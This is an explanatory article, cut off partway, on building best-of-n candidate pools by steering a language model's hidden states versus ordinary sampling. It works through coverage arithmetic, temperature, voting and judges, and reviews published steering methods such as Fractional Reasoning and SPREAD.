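# Best-of-n selection over internal interventions compared with selection over sampled outputs

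## Two ways to produce the candidates for best-of-n

Best-of-n is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model generates a pool of n candidate answers to one question, and the user sees only the one that a selector ranks highest. Most pools come from output sampling, in which one unmodified model answers the same question n times and the answers differ because a random draw decides each word. Researchers have also built pools with internal interventions, which change the numbers inside the model a little differently for each candidate and leave the prompt as it is. The selector can be the same in both cases, so a comparison of the two methods depends on how varied each pool is and how that variety affects the quality of the average candidate.

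### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes generation as repeatedly sampling one token from this distribution, appending it to the text, and running the model again on the longer text. A 500-token answer takes 500 draws, and one early draw can change the rest of the answer.

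Inside the model, each token has a hidden state h, a long list of numbers. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) gives its length as 1,536 for the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B and 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes how h passes through the layers of a standard transformer. Each layer first computes attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and adds the result to h. It then applies a small neural network to h and adds that result too. Because each layer adds to h instead of replacing it, a vector added at a middle layer is carried through to the last one. After the last layer, the model rescales h and multiplies it by a matrix to produce one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

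A formula known as the softmax turns logits into probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how evenly it spreads them. The online tutorial *Chapter 11 · Sampling* gives the rule as

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

where z(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over every token u. Take three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 the leading token rises to 0.87, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.51. Temperature never changes which token leads. As T approaches zero the draw always returns the leader, and n runs then produce n copies of one answer.

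### Picking one answer from the pool

For a question x and candidates y₁ to yₙ, best-of-n returns the candidate with the highest score r(x, yᵢ). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the procedure does not modify the underlying model, so any improvement comes from selection. Best-of-n is a form of reranking, which means scoring finished answers and reordering them, but it keeps only the top one. The scores often come from a learned judge, such as a reward model (a network trained to score answers) or a second language model instructed to grade them. Some judges score every step of a solution, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a variant that ranks each candidate by its lowest-scoring step.

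Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, needs no judge. The selector reads off each candidate's final answer and returns the most frequent one.

Suppose the question is: a shop raises a price by 20 percent and then cuts the new price by 20 percent; how does the final price compare with the original? The correct answer is 4 percent lower, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Four runs and an invented judge give this pool:

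| Candidate | Final answer | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no change | 0.62 |
| 2 | 4% lower | 0.81 |
| 3 | no change | 0.55 |
| 4 | 4% higher | 0.30 |

Best-of-4 returns candidate 2, the correct answer. A majority vote returns "no change", which is wrong, and so does a vote weighted by the judge's scores (1.17 against 0.81). But the judge's score is only a proxy for what the user wants. If the judge had given candidate 1 a score of 0.85 because its explanation was fluent, best-of-4 would have failed too. Over-scored answers like this are more likely to appear in a larger pool, and past some point, selecting harder on the proxy score can lower true quality, which is called overoptimization. If candidate 2 were not in the pool, every rule would return a wrong answer, because a selector can only choose from the candidates it is given. Researchers therefore track coverage, the share of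 problems with at least one correct candidate.

### Where the variation can enter

The candidates usually differ because each token is drawn at random. The model computes the same probabilities for the same text every time, and only the random numbers differ between runs.

Some methods change the logits, which the model computes just before sampling a token. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed bonus to the logits of tokens typical of a wanted style, such as simple or polite prose, but only when the model already ranks those tokens near the top. Temperature also changes the logits, by dividing them all by the same number. Neither method changes the hidden states or weights, so neither is an internal intervention.

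An intervention can change the hidden state h directly. Steering adds a chosen direction to h, noise adds a random one, and dropout sets a random subset of its entries to zero. Engineers normally use dropout in training and switch it off when the model answers questions. An intervention can also add small random changes to the weights, the numbers fixed in training that every layer uses to transform h, before generation starts. A weight change can be reused on every question, which makes it a persistent perturbation.

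Changing a model's hidden states or weights alters the probabilities of its outputs, while drawing another sample does not. An intervention may make an answer common that the unmodified model would produce once in ten thousand runs, but it may also make a correct answer rare. Most steered pools vary because of both the intervention and sampling, since experimenters still draw tokens at a temperature above zero. A steered pool that does well therefore needs to be compared with an unsteered pool sampled at the same temperature before the improvement can be credited to the intervention.

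### The steering formula and its strength

Steering replaces the hidden state h with

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and the number α sets its strength. A common recipe for v uses two sets of texts. To steer a model toward safe code, Taimeskhanov and colleagues average the hidden states at one layer over safe prompts, average them again over malicious prompts, and subtract the malicious average from the safe one.

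With α near zero, the answers barely change. As α grows, the output shifts toward the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove in a simplified model that the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones, which leaves a "sweet spot" where the concept is strong and the output still has some variety. Beyond it, the text degenerates. At very large α, the logits come to depend only on the added vector v, regardless of the prompt. At α = 200 with a vector for joy, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

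They also prove that steering raises the model's average error in predicting text, roughly in proportion to α² for small α, and tests on language models from small to several billion parameters showed the same U-shaped curve. Because this error is averaged over general text, performance on a particular task can still improve. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama model answered more commonsense and school-maths questions correctly over a broad range of strengths, with accuracy starting to drop at α = 0.5. In best-of-n, greater strength similarly makes the candidates differ more but also degrades more of them.

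Values of α from different papers are not comparable. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), answers turned to gibberish when α exceeded 0.4, which is far below 200. This is largely because hidden states differ greatly in size between layers and between models, so the same α can be negligible in one layer or model and overwhelming in another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore defines α as a fraction of the current hidden state's length, so α = 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as h at any layer of any model.

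### Selecting answers and selecting interventions

People use the word "selection" for two procedures, and it is easy to mistake a claim about one for a claim about the other. Best-of-n selects an answer for each question, whereas tuning selects one intervention on a set of test questions and applies it to everything that follows.

Lambert's worked example is a table of rewards with one row for each of five prompts and one column for each of four completions. Taking the best entry in every row gives an average reward of 0.76. With output sampling, the columns are arbitrary, because the first completion for one prompt has no connection to the first completion for the next. If each column instead came from one fixed steering setting, the column averages would measure how good each setting is, and the highest is 0.54. Choosing by row gives more reward because different settings do best on different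 prompts. But it requires four answers and four scores for every new question, whereas choosing by column requires one answer per question once the tuning is over. Two other columns average 0.52, so with only five prompts the best column could be ahead by luck.

Published steering work mostly tunes the layer and strength of the intervention. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a search over two layers and five strengths, tested on answers to five questions. The search selects the combination that expresses the wanted trait most strongly while coherence stays at 75 or above, and then tries finer steps around that strength. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers prose between calm and storm, reports a grid of 28 layers by 8 strengths, or 224 settings, each scored for control and coherence. Neither search is best-of-n,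 but the 224 settings could supply candidates if someone ran several of them on each new question and had a selector pick among the answers.

### Why anyone would change the inside

Proponents of internal interventions object that sampled answers differ in wording but share the same mistake. In *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering*, Tran Ho Khanh, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write that a model under repeated sampling "recites the same error", and Zhu and colleagues write that the selector is "left with paraphrases". Both teams therefore add a different vector to each parallel run to push the hidden states apart.

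There is good evidence that sampled answers often repeat the same error. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) drew eight answers per problem from Qwen3 models and computed the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are the same. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, that chance was 38% for the 8-billion-parameter model with its reasoning mode off and 51% with it on. On the AIME contest problems, the figures were 14% and 26%. Reasoning raised the chance in all ten pairings of dataset and model size, and the pattern held when Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters. If the pattern also holds for larger models, repeated errors are a bigger problem for the reasoning models that people now use on hard questions.

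Voting suffers most when samples share the same errors. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. On 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B, and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, the 64-sample vote had lower expected accuracy than a single sample. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen, because accuracy improved a great deal on a few questions. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar failure for a frontier model. A vote over three Gemini runs scored 77.38, below the 78.54 of one plain call, because two or more runs often misread the video in the same way.

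A judge or an exact checker can do better than a vote if the right answer is in the pool. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) treats that as a separate obstacle, and counts "rescues", where a selector replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, and "regressions", where it does the reverse. Extra variety could help by adding a correct answer that was missing or by splitting a wrong majority.

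More variety does not always improve results, though. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gave eight parallel attempts at olympiad problems different strategy prompts, hoping that their errors would differ. Ordinary sampling at T = 1 averaged 39.3 of 50 over 21 runs. Three mixtures of prompts scored 40, 40 and 38, and using any one alternative strategy for all eight attempts did no better on average than the original prompt. In a separate analysis, the competition hosts estimated that 20 attempts would include at least one correct answer on about 45.5 problems, while the best vote scored 42. The pool sizes differ, so selection does not explain the whole gap, but the gap suggests that a better selector might have raised the score more than a more varied pool. Nitarach changed prompts, not hidden states, so the result is a reason for caution about internal interventions but does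 not test them. Tran Ho Khanh and colleagues concede that pushing hidden states apart does not necessarily produce different reasoning.

Anyone choosing between the two methods has four questions to settle:

- How much does the intervention gain? It has to bring in enough correct answers that output sampling would miss to make up for the candidates it spoils.
- Is the comparison fair? A steered pool can beat ordinary sampling at a poor temperature and lose to it at a good one.
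- What will pick the answer? An exact checker can use a single correct candidate among a hundred wrong ones, while a vote will usually discard it and a learned judge may miss it.
- What does it cost? Steering needs access to the hidden states, time to tune the layer and strength, and extra computation during generation, and the same budget could buy more ordinary samples.

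## Estimating what a more varied pool can add

An intervention has to bring in more correct answers than it spoils, and simple arithmetic gives the terms of that trade before anyone builds a steered pool. Take a problem that the unmodified model solves in a fraction p of its attempts. Separate attempts use separate random draws, so all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

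For p = 0.20 and n = 8 this is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83.2%.

The formula holds for one problem at a time, so putting a model's average accuracy into it greatly overestimates coverage. In Iyengar (2026), *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would reach 96% coverage. The measured rates for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Researchers therefore estimate coverage problem by problem. For each one, they draw a large number N of samples, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that n samples picked from the N include a correct one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives this as 1 − C(N − c, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

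### Mixed success rates at the same average

Now let each candidate come from a different intervention, with success rates p₁ to pₙ on this problem. Coverage becomes 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where Π stands for the product of all n failure rates. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the product of n non-negative numbers is never larger than their average raised to the power n. The average failure rate is 1 − p̄, where p̄ is the average success rate, so

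Π(1 − pᵢ) ≤ (1 − p̄)ⁿ

At equal average success, the mixed pool has at least as much coverage as n samples from one model, and more unless all the success rates are the same. For example, if two candidates have success rates p̄ + d and p̄ − d, both fail with probability (1 − p̄)² − d², which is d² less than if both had rate p̄.

The bonus is small, though, and a modest loss of quality wipes it out:

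| Success rates of the eight candidates | Average | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| eight at 0.20 | 0.20 | 83.2% |
| four at 0.05, four at 0.35 | 0.20 | 85.5% |
| four at 0.02, four at 0.28 | 0.15 | 75.2% |

A sevenfold difference in accuracy between the good and bad interventions adds just over two points. With the same spread of 0.15 above and below the average, the mixed pool matches ordinary sampling when its average is 0.186, so a 1.4-point drop in average accuracy cancels the gain.

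*Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) reports an example of this loss in a task where a model writes four guesses to help find the right taxonomy entry for a fact. Plain sampling reached the right entry for 73.5% of facts, compared with 66.4% for prompts that demanded different guesses and 68.2% for prompts that assigned each guess a different aspect of the fact. Both kinds of prompt reduced the overlap between searches, but they made the first guess alone worse, at 55.5% and 60.4% respectively, compared with 63.3% for plain sampling.

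### Problems the model almost never solves

Variety helps much more on a problem that ordinary sampling almost never solves. If the unmodified model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, eight samples give 0.8% coverage. Replacing one of those samples with one from an intervention that solves the problem 30% of the time raises coverage to 1 − 0.7 × 0.999⁷, or 30.5%. Matching that would take about 360 ordinary samples.

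Nobody knows in advance which problems an intervention will unlock, so it also replaces an ordinary sample on the problems it doesn't unlock. If it always fails on those, coverage there falls by p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the amount the ordinary sample would have added. For n = 8, this loss is 4.2 points on a problem with p = 0.20 and 0.4 points on one the model solves half the time, and it never exceeds 4.9 points. The gains therefore make up for the losses if there is at least one such unlockable problem for every seven problems at p = 0.20.

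*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) also finds that an extra sample matters mostly on problems of intermediate difficulty relative to the size of the pool. For n = 8, the paper's formula puts this range at single-answer success rates of roughly 2% to 33%. The model solves easier problems anyway, and harder ones stay unsolved unless something raises their success rate into that range.

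A comparison made at one pool size can therefore mislead. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) proves, in a simple model, that the coverage gap between a more and a less diverse sampler rises to a single peak and then shrinks toward zero as the number of samples grows. For instance, raising p, the chance that one sample succeeds, from 0.05 to 0.10 increases coverage by 5 percentage points with one sample, 26 points with 13, and less than 1 point with 100.

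### Drawing the interventions at random

Many methods pick an intervention at random for each candidate. Each candidate is then independently correct with probability p̄, so coverage is exactly 1 − (1 − p̄)ⁿ. This is the formula for ordinary sampling, applied to a mixture of models whose success rate is p̄. Unequal success rates no longer raise coverage, because that gain depended on guaranteeing each intervention a place in the pool. In the example of the unlocked problem, drawing at random from the same eight settings gives 26.9% coverage instead of 30.5%, since about a third of pools never include the useful setting.

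Random drawing can thus help on a problem only if p̄ is higher than the unmodified model's p. If the interventions lower success on some problems, the gains have to come on problems where success was near zero, because coverage is most sensitive to p there. With eight candidates, raising p by one percentage point adds about eight points of coverage near p = 0, 1.7 points at p = 0.20 and 0.06 at p = 0.50. For example, a mixture might lower success from 50% to 45% on easy problems and raise it from zero to 5% on an equal number of hard ones. Average accuracy would stay the same, but coverage would fall by under half a point on the easy problems and rise by 34 points on the hard ones.

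In practice the failures often overlap. Iyengar proves that giving part of a budget to a second model helps only if that model is better than the main model on the problems the main model still fails. On MATH, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B correlate at 0.80. A forecast based on independent failures put the gain from mixing the two at 5 points, but the actual gain was 1.6. Versions of a single model produced by different interventions share all of its training, so their failures may overlap even more.

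*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested a mixture of whole answers from a base version of Qwen3-4B and a version trained further with reinforcement learning. At 19% single-answer accuracy on contest problems, the mixture reached 61% coverage with 256 samples, close to the coverage of the trained model alone. Combining the two models within each answer gave higher coverage at the same accuracy.

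A mixed pool also has to beat the best single setting. On any one problem, eight candidates from the best intervention do at least as well as a mixture. If each has a 0.35 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96.8%. Mixing helps only when different problems need different interventions. Orly and colleagues compare two specialist settings, each good at one kind of problem and useless at the other, with one compromise setting that is mediocre at both. Splitting the candidates evenly between the specialists does better if (1 − s) < (1 − c)², where s is a specialist's success rate on its own kind of problem and c is the compromise's rate. For small rates, s has to be about twice c. If the unmodified model scores 0.20 on both kinds, each intervention must score above 0.36 on its own kind.

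### Varying the prompt

Changing the prompt is a cheaper way to vary the pool, and it has a more developed theory. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, start from two assumptions. On every solvable question, success varies between prompts by at least some amount μ. And any one changed prompt, used for all n attempts, fails on at most a fraction ε more questions than the original prompt does. They then bound the failure rate of the varied pool, F(varied), by

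F(varied) ≤ [F(plain) − L(plain)] / (1 + C) + L(varied)

where L is the share of questions that stay unsolved however many samples one draws, and C grows in proportion to μ²n/(1 + ε). They conclude that variety leaves fewer questions permanently unsolved and makes failures fall faster as n grows.

The proof uses the same inequality of means, but the printed bound is too strong. Suppose two prompts each solve a different half of the questions, and succeed on those questions half the time. One attempt then fails 75% of the time with either method, but the formula at n = 1 puts the varied pool's failure rate below 25%. Subtracting L(varied) instead of L(plain) removes the contradiction for two or more attempts, and both conclusions still hold in a weaker form. They depend mostly on the assumption about ε, which requires each changed prompt to match the original's coverage by itself. A steering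 vector that damages many answers would not meet this requirement.

In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 answers to each question. On the MBPP programming problems, adding varied coding instructions, such as a request for a functional style, raised coverage from 82.1% to 89.9%. Adding random lines from the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", which are irrelevant to the task, did not help (81.6%). Wang and colleagues also compared inserted texts ranging from baking tips to a verbatim repeat of the question, and found that ideas for solving the question helped most.

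In another test, four models wrote ideas for solving each question, and Wang and colleagues added one idea to the prompt for each attempt. Coverage rose from 78.5% to 87% on the MMLU-Pro reasoning questions, from 73% to 79% on MATH, and from 90.9% to 95.1% on the HumanEval programming problems. Variety probably explains only part of these gains. Stronger idea-writers gave better results, so some of the improvement may come from another model's knowledge, and the MATH gain is six problems out of 100. Those runs also used a fixed temperature of 0.6. When Wang and colleagues tried several temperatures on HumanEval, ordinary sampling improved too, and the best pool with varied instructions beat the best ordinary pool by 2.6%. The benefit was also smaller for larger models. For Qwen2.5 on HumanEval, ideas from four models added 5.4 points at 7 billion parameters but 1.9 at 72 billion, where ordinary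 sampling already covered 96.3% and ideas the model wrote for itself added nothing.

### What temperature adds

Anyone who samples can change the temperature with no extra work, so an internal intervention should add more than temperature does. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) drew 1,024 answers per problem at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2. Across four small Qwen3 models and five benchmarks, the answers from all twelve temperatures together covered 7.3 percentage points more problems than those from T = 0.6 alone. On the AIME 2025 contest, the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 60% to 73.3%, or four more problems out of 30.

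The wider pool had about twelve times as many samples, which would normally explain a gain. Wu and colleagues tested this in one case, using the same model and contest at T = 0.7, and 13,312 samples solved no more problems than 1,024. The extra samples did include some new correct final answers, but the team discarded these as lucky guesses because a GPT-5 review found the reasoning behind them invalid.

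Some of the differences between temperatures may also be luck. In one of their examples, the model solved a problem twice in 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both settings, all 1,024 attempts at T = 0.9 would still fail 13.5% of the time.

Orly and colleagues revisited the question with four models, typically drawing 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On most problems, success rose to a single peak as temperature increased and then fell. For every fixed temperature, there was some pool size at which the best possible split across temperatures did about 10% better. But most of that advantage disappeared when they chose one temperature to suit each pool size, because problems of similar difficulty usually share a range of workable temperatures. They add that settings with more dimensions than temperature might separate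 problems more sharply. Steering has many more dimensions, so their result does not rule out a larger gain from varying it.

On a single problem, coverage rises whenever p, the chance that one sample is correct, does, so the same temperature is best for every n. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) proves, however, that across many problems a larger pool favours a higher temperature if raising the temperature helps the rarely solved problems proportionally more than the others. A temperature tuned for single answers may therefore be a poor baseline for a pool of 64.

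Other output-level methods try to get variety with less loss of accuracy. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that changing only the first token of the reasoning gave better coverage at 8 to 32 samples than temperatures of 1.3 and 1.6, and largely kept single-answer accuracy. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) adjusts next-token probabilities so that a pool of fixed size is more likely to include good alternatives. At a temperature of 0.9, this raised a 7-billion-parameter maths model's score on MATH-500 from 53% to 71.6%. The largest gains came at temperatures where ordinary sampling was least reliable, so part of the improvement comes from undoing the damage done by high temperature.

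### Trading single-answer accuracy for coverage

Coverage and the quality of a single answer can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) compared models with thinking mode on and off in 60 matched settings. Thinking improved the quality of a single answer in 44 settings and coverage in 36, and the two moved in opposite directions in 23.

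Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, watched the trade develop while they fine-tuned small models on maths. Single-answer accuracy kept rising, but coverage with 4 or 32 samples peaked early and then fell, as the models settled on one line of reasoning for each question. Dang and colleagues bound average coverage by

coverage ≤ 1 − (b² + v)^(n/2)

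where b is the average error rate and v is the variance of the success rate across problems. The bound is exact for two samples and only an upper limit for more. Variance does harm here because it leaves some problems hopeless. If a model solves every problem half the time, eight samples cover 99.6% of them. If it always solves half the problems and never the rest, average accuracy is the same and coverage is stuck at 50%. So differences in success between problems lower coverage, whereas differences between interventions on the same problem raise it.

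In the tests, raising the temperature reduced the variance but increased the average error. Averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint (saved copies of the model from different stages of training) reduced both, and improved results on MATH-500 by 5 to 7% when a vote or a learned judge picked the answer. Although this method changes the weights, a single fixed model still produced the whole pool by ordinary sampling.

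Dang and colleagues also estimated how much coverage a model loses by repeating answers. With four ordinary samples, a small Gemma model covered 67% of the GSM8K school-maths problems. Its four most probable distinct answers would have covered 83%, a gain of 16 points from answers the model could already produce.

### Why voting gains less than best-of-n

With a perfect checker, best-of-n eventually succeeds on any problem where p is above zero. Wang and colleagues prove that a majority vote succeeds in the long run only if the correct answer is the most probable one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses the same distinction to explain why coverage keeps rising with more samples while voting levels off.

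Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.30, one wrong answer has 0.40, and the rest is spread thinly over other answers. Eight samples give 94.2% coverage, but as the number of samples grows, a vote settles on the wrong answer. If the interventions add variety by splitting the leading wrong answer into two different ones at 0.20 each, the correct answer wins the vote, even though its probability and the coverage are unchanged. The interventions could equally reduce the correct answer's lead on a problem where the vote used to succeed.

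On MATH, Wang and colleagues found that varied prompts did not consistently improve accuracy when a vote chose the answer. This fits Nitarach's olympiad experiment, where strategy prompts also failed to improve voting accuracy. The intervention that solves a nearly hopeless problem 30% of the time does not help a vote either, because it adds at most about one correct answer, and the other seven answers will often agree on the same mistake.

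### From coverage to delivered accuracy

The user receives one answer, so a correct candidate helps only if the selector picks it. *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026) expresses the gain over a random pick as the best candidate's advantage over the average one, minus what the selector loses by not choosing the best. A more varied pool can increase both the advantage and the loss.

The loss from imperfect selection is often large. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) drew 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions from a model that was right 20.9% of the time. Coverage was 77%, and selecting with a perfect checker matched it, while voting reached 45.5% accuracy. Best-of-32 accuracy was 53% when 10% of the checker's verdicts were flipped at random, and 21% when half were flipped, no better than a random pick. Iyengar reports a wider gap for Llama-3-8B-Instruct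 on MATH, where coverage reached 98% with enough samples while voting stayed near 43%.

Interventions that make hard problems solvable usually produce pools in which only a minority of answers are correct, and selectors differ greatly in how often they find a correct one. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), a learned judge picked a correct answer from 93% of such pools on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, but from only 38% on GSM8K.

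On the nearly hopeless problem, an imperfect checker lowers the intervention's 30% chance of success. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a selector picks at random among the accepted candidates. If the pool holds one correct answer and seven wrong ones, the user gets the correct one 64% of the time, which reduces the 30% to about 19%. With 63 wrong answers instead of seven, the user gets the correct one only 14% of the time.

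## Building the pool by steering hidden states

A steered pool can beat output sampling if the interventions make some nearly hopeless problems solvable without spoiling many of the other candidates. Three published methods attempt this. Fractional Reasoning adds one direction to the hidden states at many different strengths. SPREAD computes a separate steering vector for each parallel run at a few points in the answer, and STARS does so at every token. Only Fractional Reasoning has best-of-n results. The experiments on SPREAD and STARS measured what the pools contained, so they don't show whether a selector would have found the better answers.

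### Fractional Reasoning: one direction at many strengths

An instruction such as "think step by step" shifts a model's hidden states, but the user cannot choose how far. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute*, turn the shift into a steering vector with an adjustable strength. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Put two opposite instructions in front of each question in a set. One asks for detailed step-by-step reasoning, and the other asks for a direct answer.
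2. Run the model on both versions, record the hidden state of the last token at every layer, and subtract the direct version from the step-by-step version.
3. Find the direction v, of length 1, along which these differences are largest. It maximises the average of (v·d)² over all the differences d, which makes it their first principal direction.
4. On a new question, with neither instruction in the prompt, add αv to the hidden state of every token, then rescale the result to its original length.
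5. Generate answers at 20 values of α between −0.15 and 0.15, and let a selector pick one.

The rescaling in step 4 is

h' = (h + αv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + αv‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (4, 0) and αv is (0, 3), the sum is (4, 3), which has length 5. Rescaling brings it back to length 4, at (3.2, 2.4). The hidden state turns toward v but does not grow, so later layers receive numbers of the usual size.

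Positive α makes the model reason at greater length, and negative α makes it answer quickly. In one of the paper's examples, a 200 GB download runs at 2 GB a minute, stops at 40% for a 20-minute restart, and then begins again from zero, so it takes 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B answered 120. At α = 0.12 it worked through the problem and reached 160, and at α = −0.12 it answered 120 in one sentence. Steering added a correct candidate, but a majority vote over the three answers would still return 120.

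Liu and colleagues selected answers either by majority vote or with a process reward model, a learned judge that scores each step of a solution. They tested two ordinary models and a version of Qwen-7B trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The accuracies, in percent, cover MATH-500, GSM8K and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Test | One answer | Vote | Best-of-n | Steered vote | Steered best-of-n |
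|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 30.0 | 39.2 | 36.6 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 74.6 | 86.9 | 79.1 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPQA | 30.4 | 31.8 | 34.7 | 37.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 74.2 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 81.4 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 85.7 | 87.9 | 91.2 | 93.1 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 33.7 | 36.9 | 34.3 | 40.4 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 7B | GSM8K | 78.6 | 87.1 | 88.7 | 92.7 | 93.6 |
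| DeepSeek-distilled 7B | GPQA | 41.4 | 48.5 | 41.1 | 52.5 | 47.9 |

Steering improved both selectors in every row. The largest gain, 11.2 points for best-of-n with Llama on GSM8K, is the least convincing. Without steering, the vote scored 86.9% there and best-of-n only 79.1%, which suggests that the judge chose badly from the unsteered pool. Steering added just 2.6 points to the vote. When the better selector is used for each pool, the gains across the eight rows are only 2.8 to 5.2 points. On GPQA's 198 questions, 5.2 points is about ten questions.

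Variety may not be the reason for these gains. Liu and colleagues do not report accuracy at each strength, and a single well-chosen positive α, used for every candidate, might have done as well as the whole range. They kept the sampling temperature at 0.7 for the ordinary models and 0.6 for the distilled one, so a better temperature might have closed part of the gap. They report the accuracy of the selected answers but not coverage, so it is unclear whether steering added correct answers or made existing ones easier for the selector to find.

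The descriptions of the baselines are also unclear. The main text gives 20 steering strengths and 20 unsteered answers per question. Elsewhere, the paper gives 256 samples for voting with ordinary models and 100 with reasoning models, and an appendix describes five answers at each strength. Twenty strengths with five answers each would make 100, which matches only the figure for reasoning models. The paper also takes some baselines from other reports without listing which ones. These may be only the asterisked scores of frontier models such as GPT-4o, but readers cannot be sure that every score in the table came from pools of equal size.

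### SPREAD: pushing parallel runs apart

Fractional Reasoning varies only how thoroughly the model reasons. SPREAD, a method by Tran Ho Khanh and colleagues, pushes the hidden states of different answers apart without choosing in advance which property to vary. It generates all n answers in parallel. After tokens 100, 600, 1,100 and 1,600, it uses the current hidden states to compute one vector per run, then adds that vector at every following token until the next of these points.

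Let the columns of H be the n hidden states and the columns of V the steering vectors. SPREAD looks for the V that maximises

log det[I + (H + V)ᵀ(H + V)], with ‖vᵢ‖² ≤ αᵢ for every run i

where I is the identity matrix and αᵢ limits how far the method may push run i. The determinant adds up squared volumes. Any group of hidden states spans a slanted box, which is a parallelogram for two states, and the determinant is the sum of the squared volumes of these boxes over every possible group of runs. Counting every group matters because volume for the whole pool alone could reward pushing one run far away and leaving the rest bunched together.

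With two runs whose steered hidden states are a and b, the determinant is

(1 + ‖a‖²)(1 + ‖b‖²) − (a·b)²

The last term is largest when a and b point the same way, so agreement lowers the score. Suppose both runs start at (2, 0) and each steering vector may have length 1 at most:

| Steering vectors | Steered hidden states | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 0) and (2, 0) | 9 |
| both forward | (3, 0) and (3, 0) | 19 |
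| one up, one down | (2, 1) and (2, −1) | 27 |
| both partly forward, one up, one down | (2.5, 0.87) and (2.5, −0.87) | 33.75 |

Volume is only a rough measure of how differently the runs reason. Pushing the runs apart increases it more than pushing both forward, but doing some of each increases it most, because longer hidden states also add volume. SPREAD therefore uses part of its limited push to lengthen them, which doesn't separate the runs. The volume also stays the same if a hidden state a is replaced by −a, although that reversal could change the output completely.

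No known efficient method always finds the best V. SPREAD adjusts one vector at a time, keeping it at the maximum allowed length, and repeats this for 20 rounds. Tran Ho Khanh and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the procedure approaches a point where small adjustments no longer help, though this point may not be the best solution.

The steering vector is probably very small relative to the hidden state. The limit is αᵢ = C‖hᵢ‖/p, where p is the number of entries in the hidden state (1,536 here) and C is 1 or 10. For a hidden state of length 100, the steering vector would be about 0.3% as long at C = 1 and 0.8% at C = 10. The experiments steer at layer 28, the last layer of both models tested. If SPREAD adds the vector to that layer's output, as the paper's formula indicates, no later layer can process it. Its direct effect is to raise the logits of some tokens and lower others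 by nearly constant amounts, much as editing the logits directly would.

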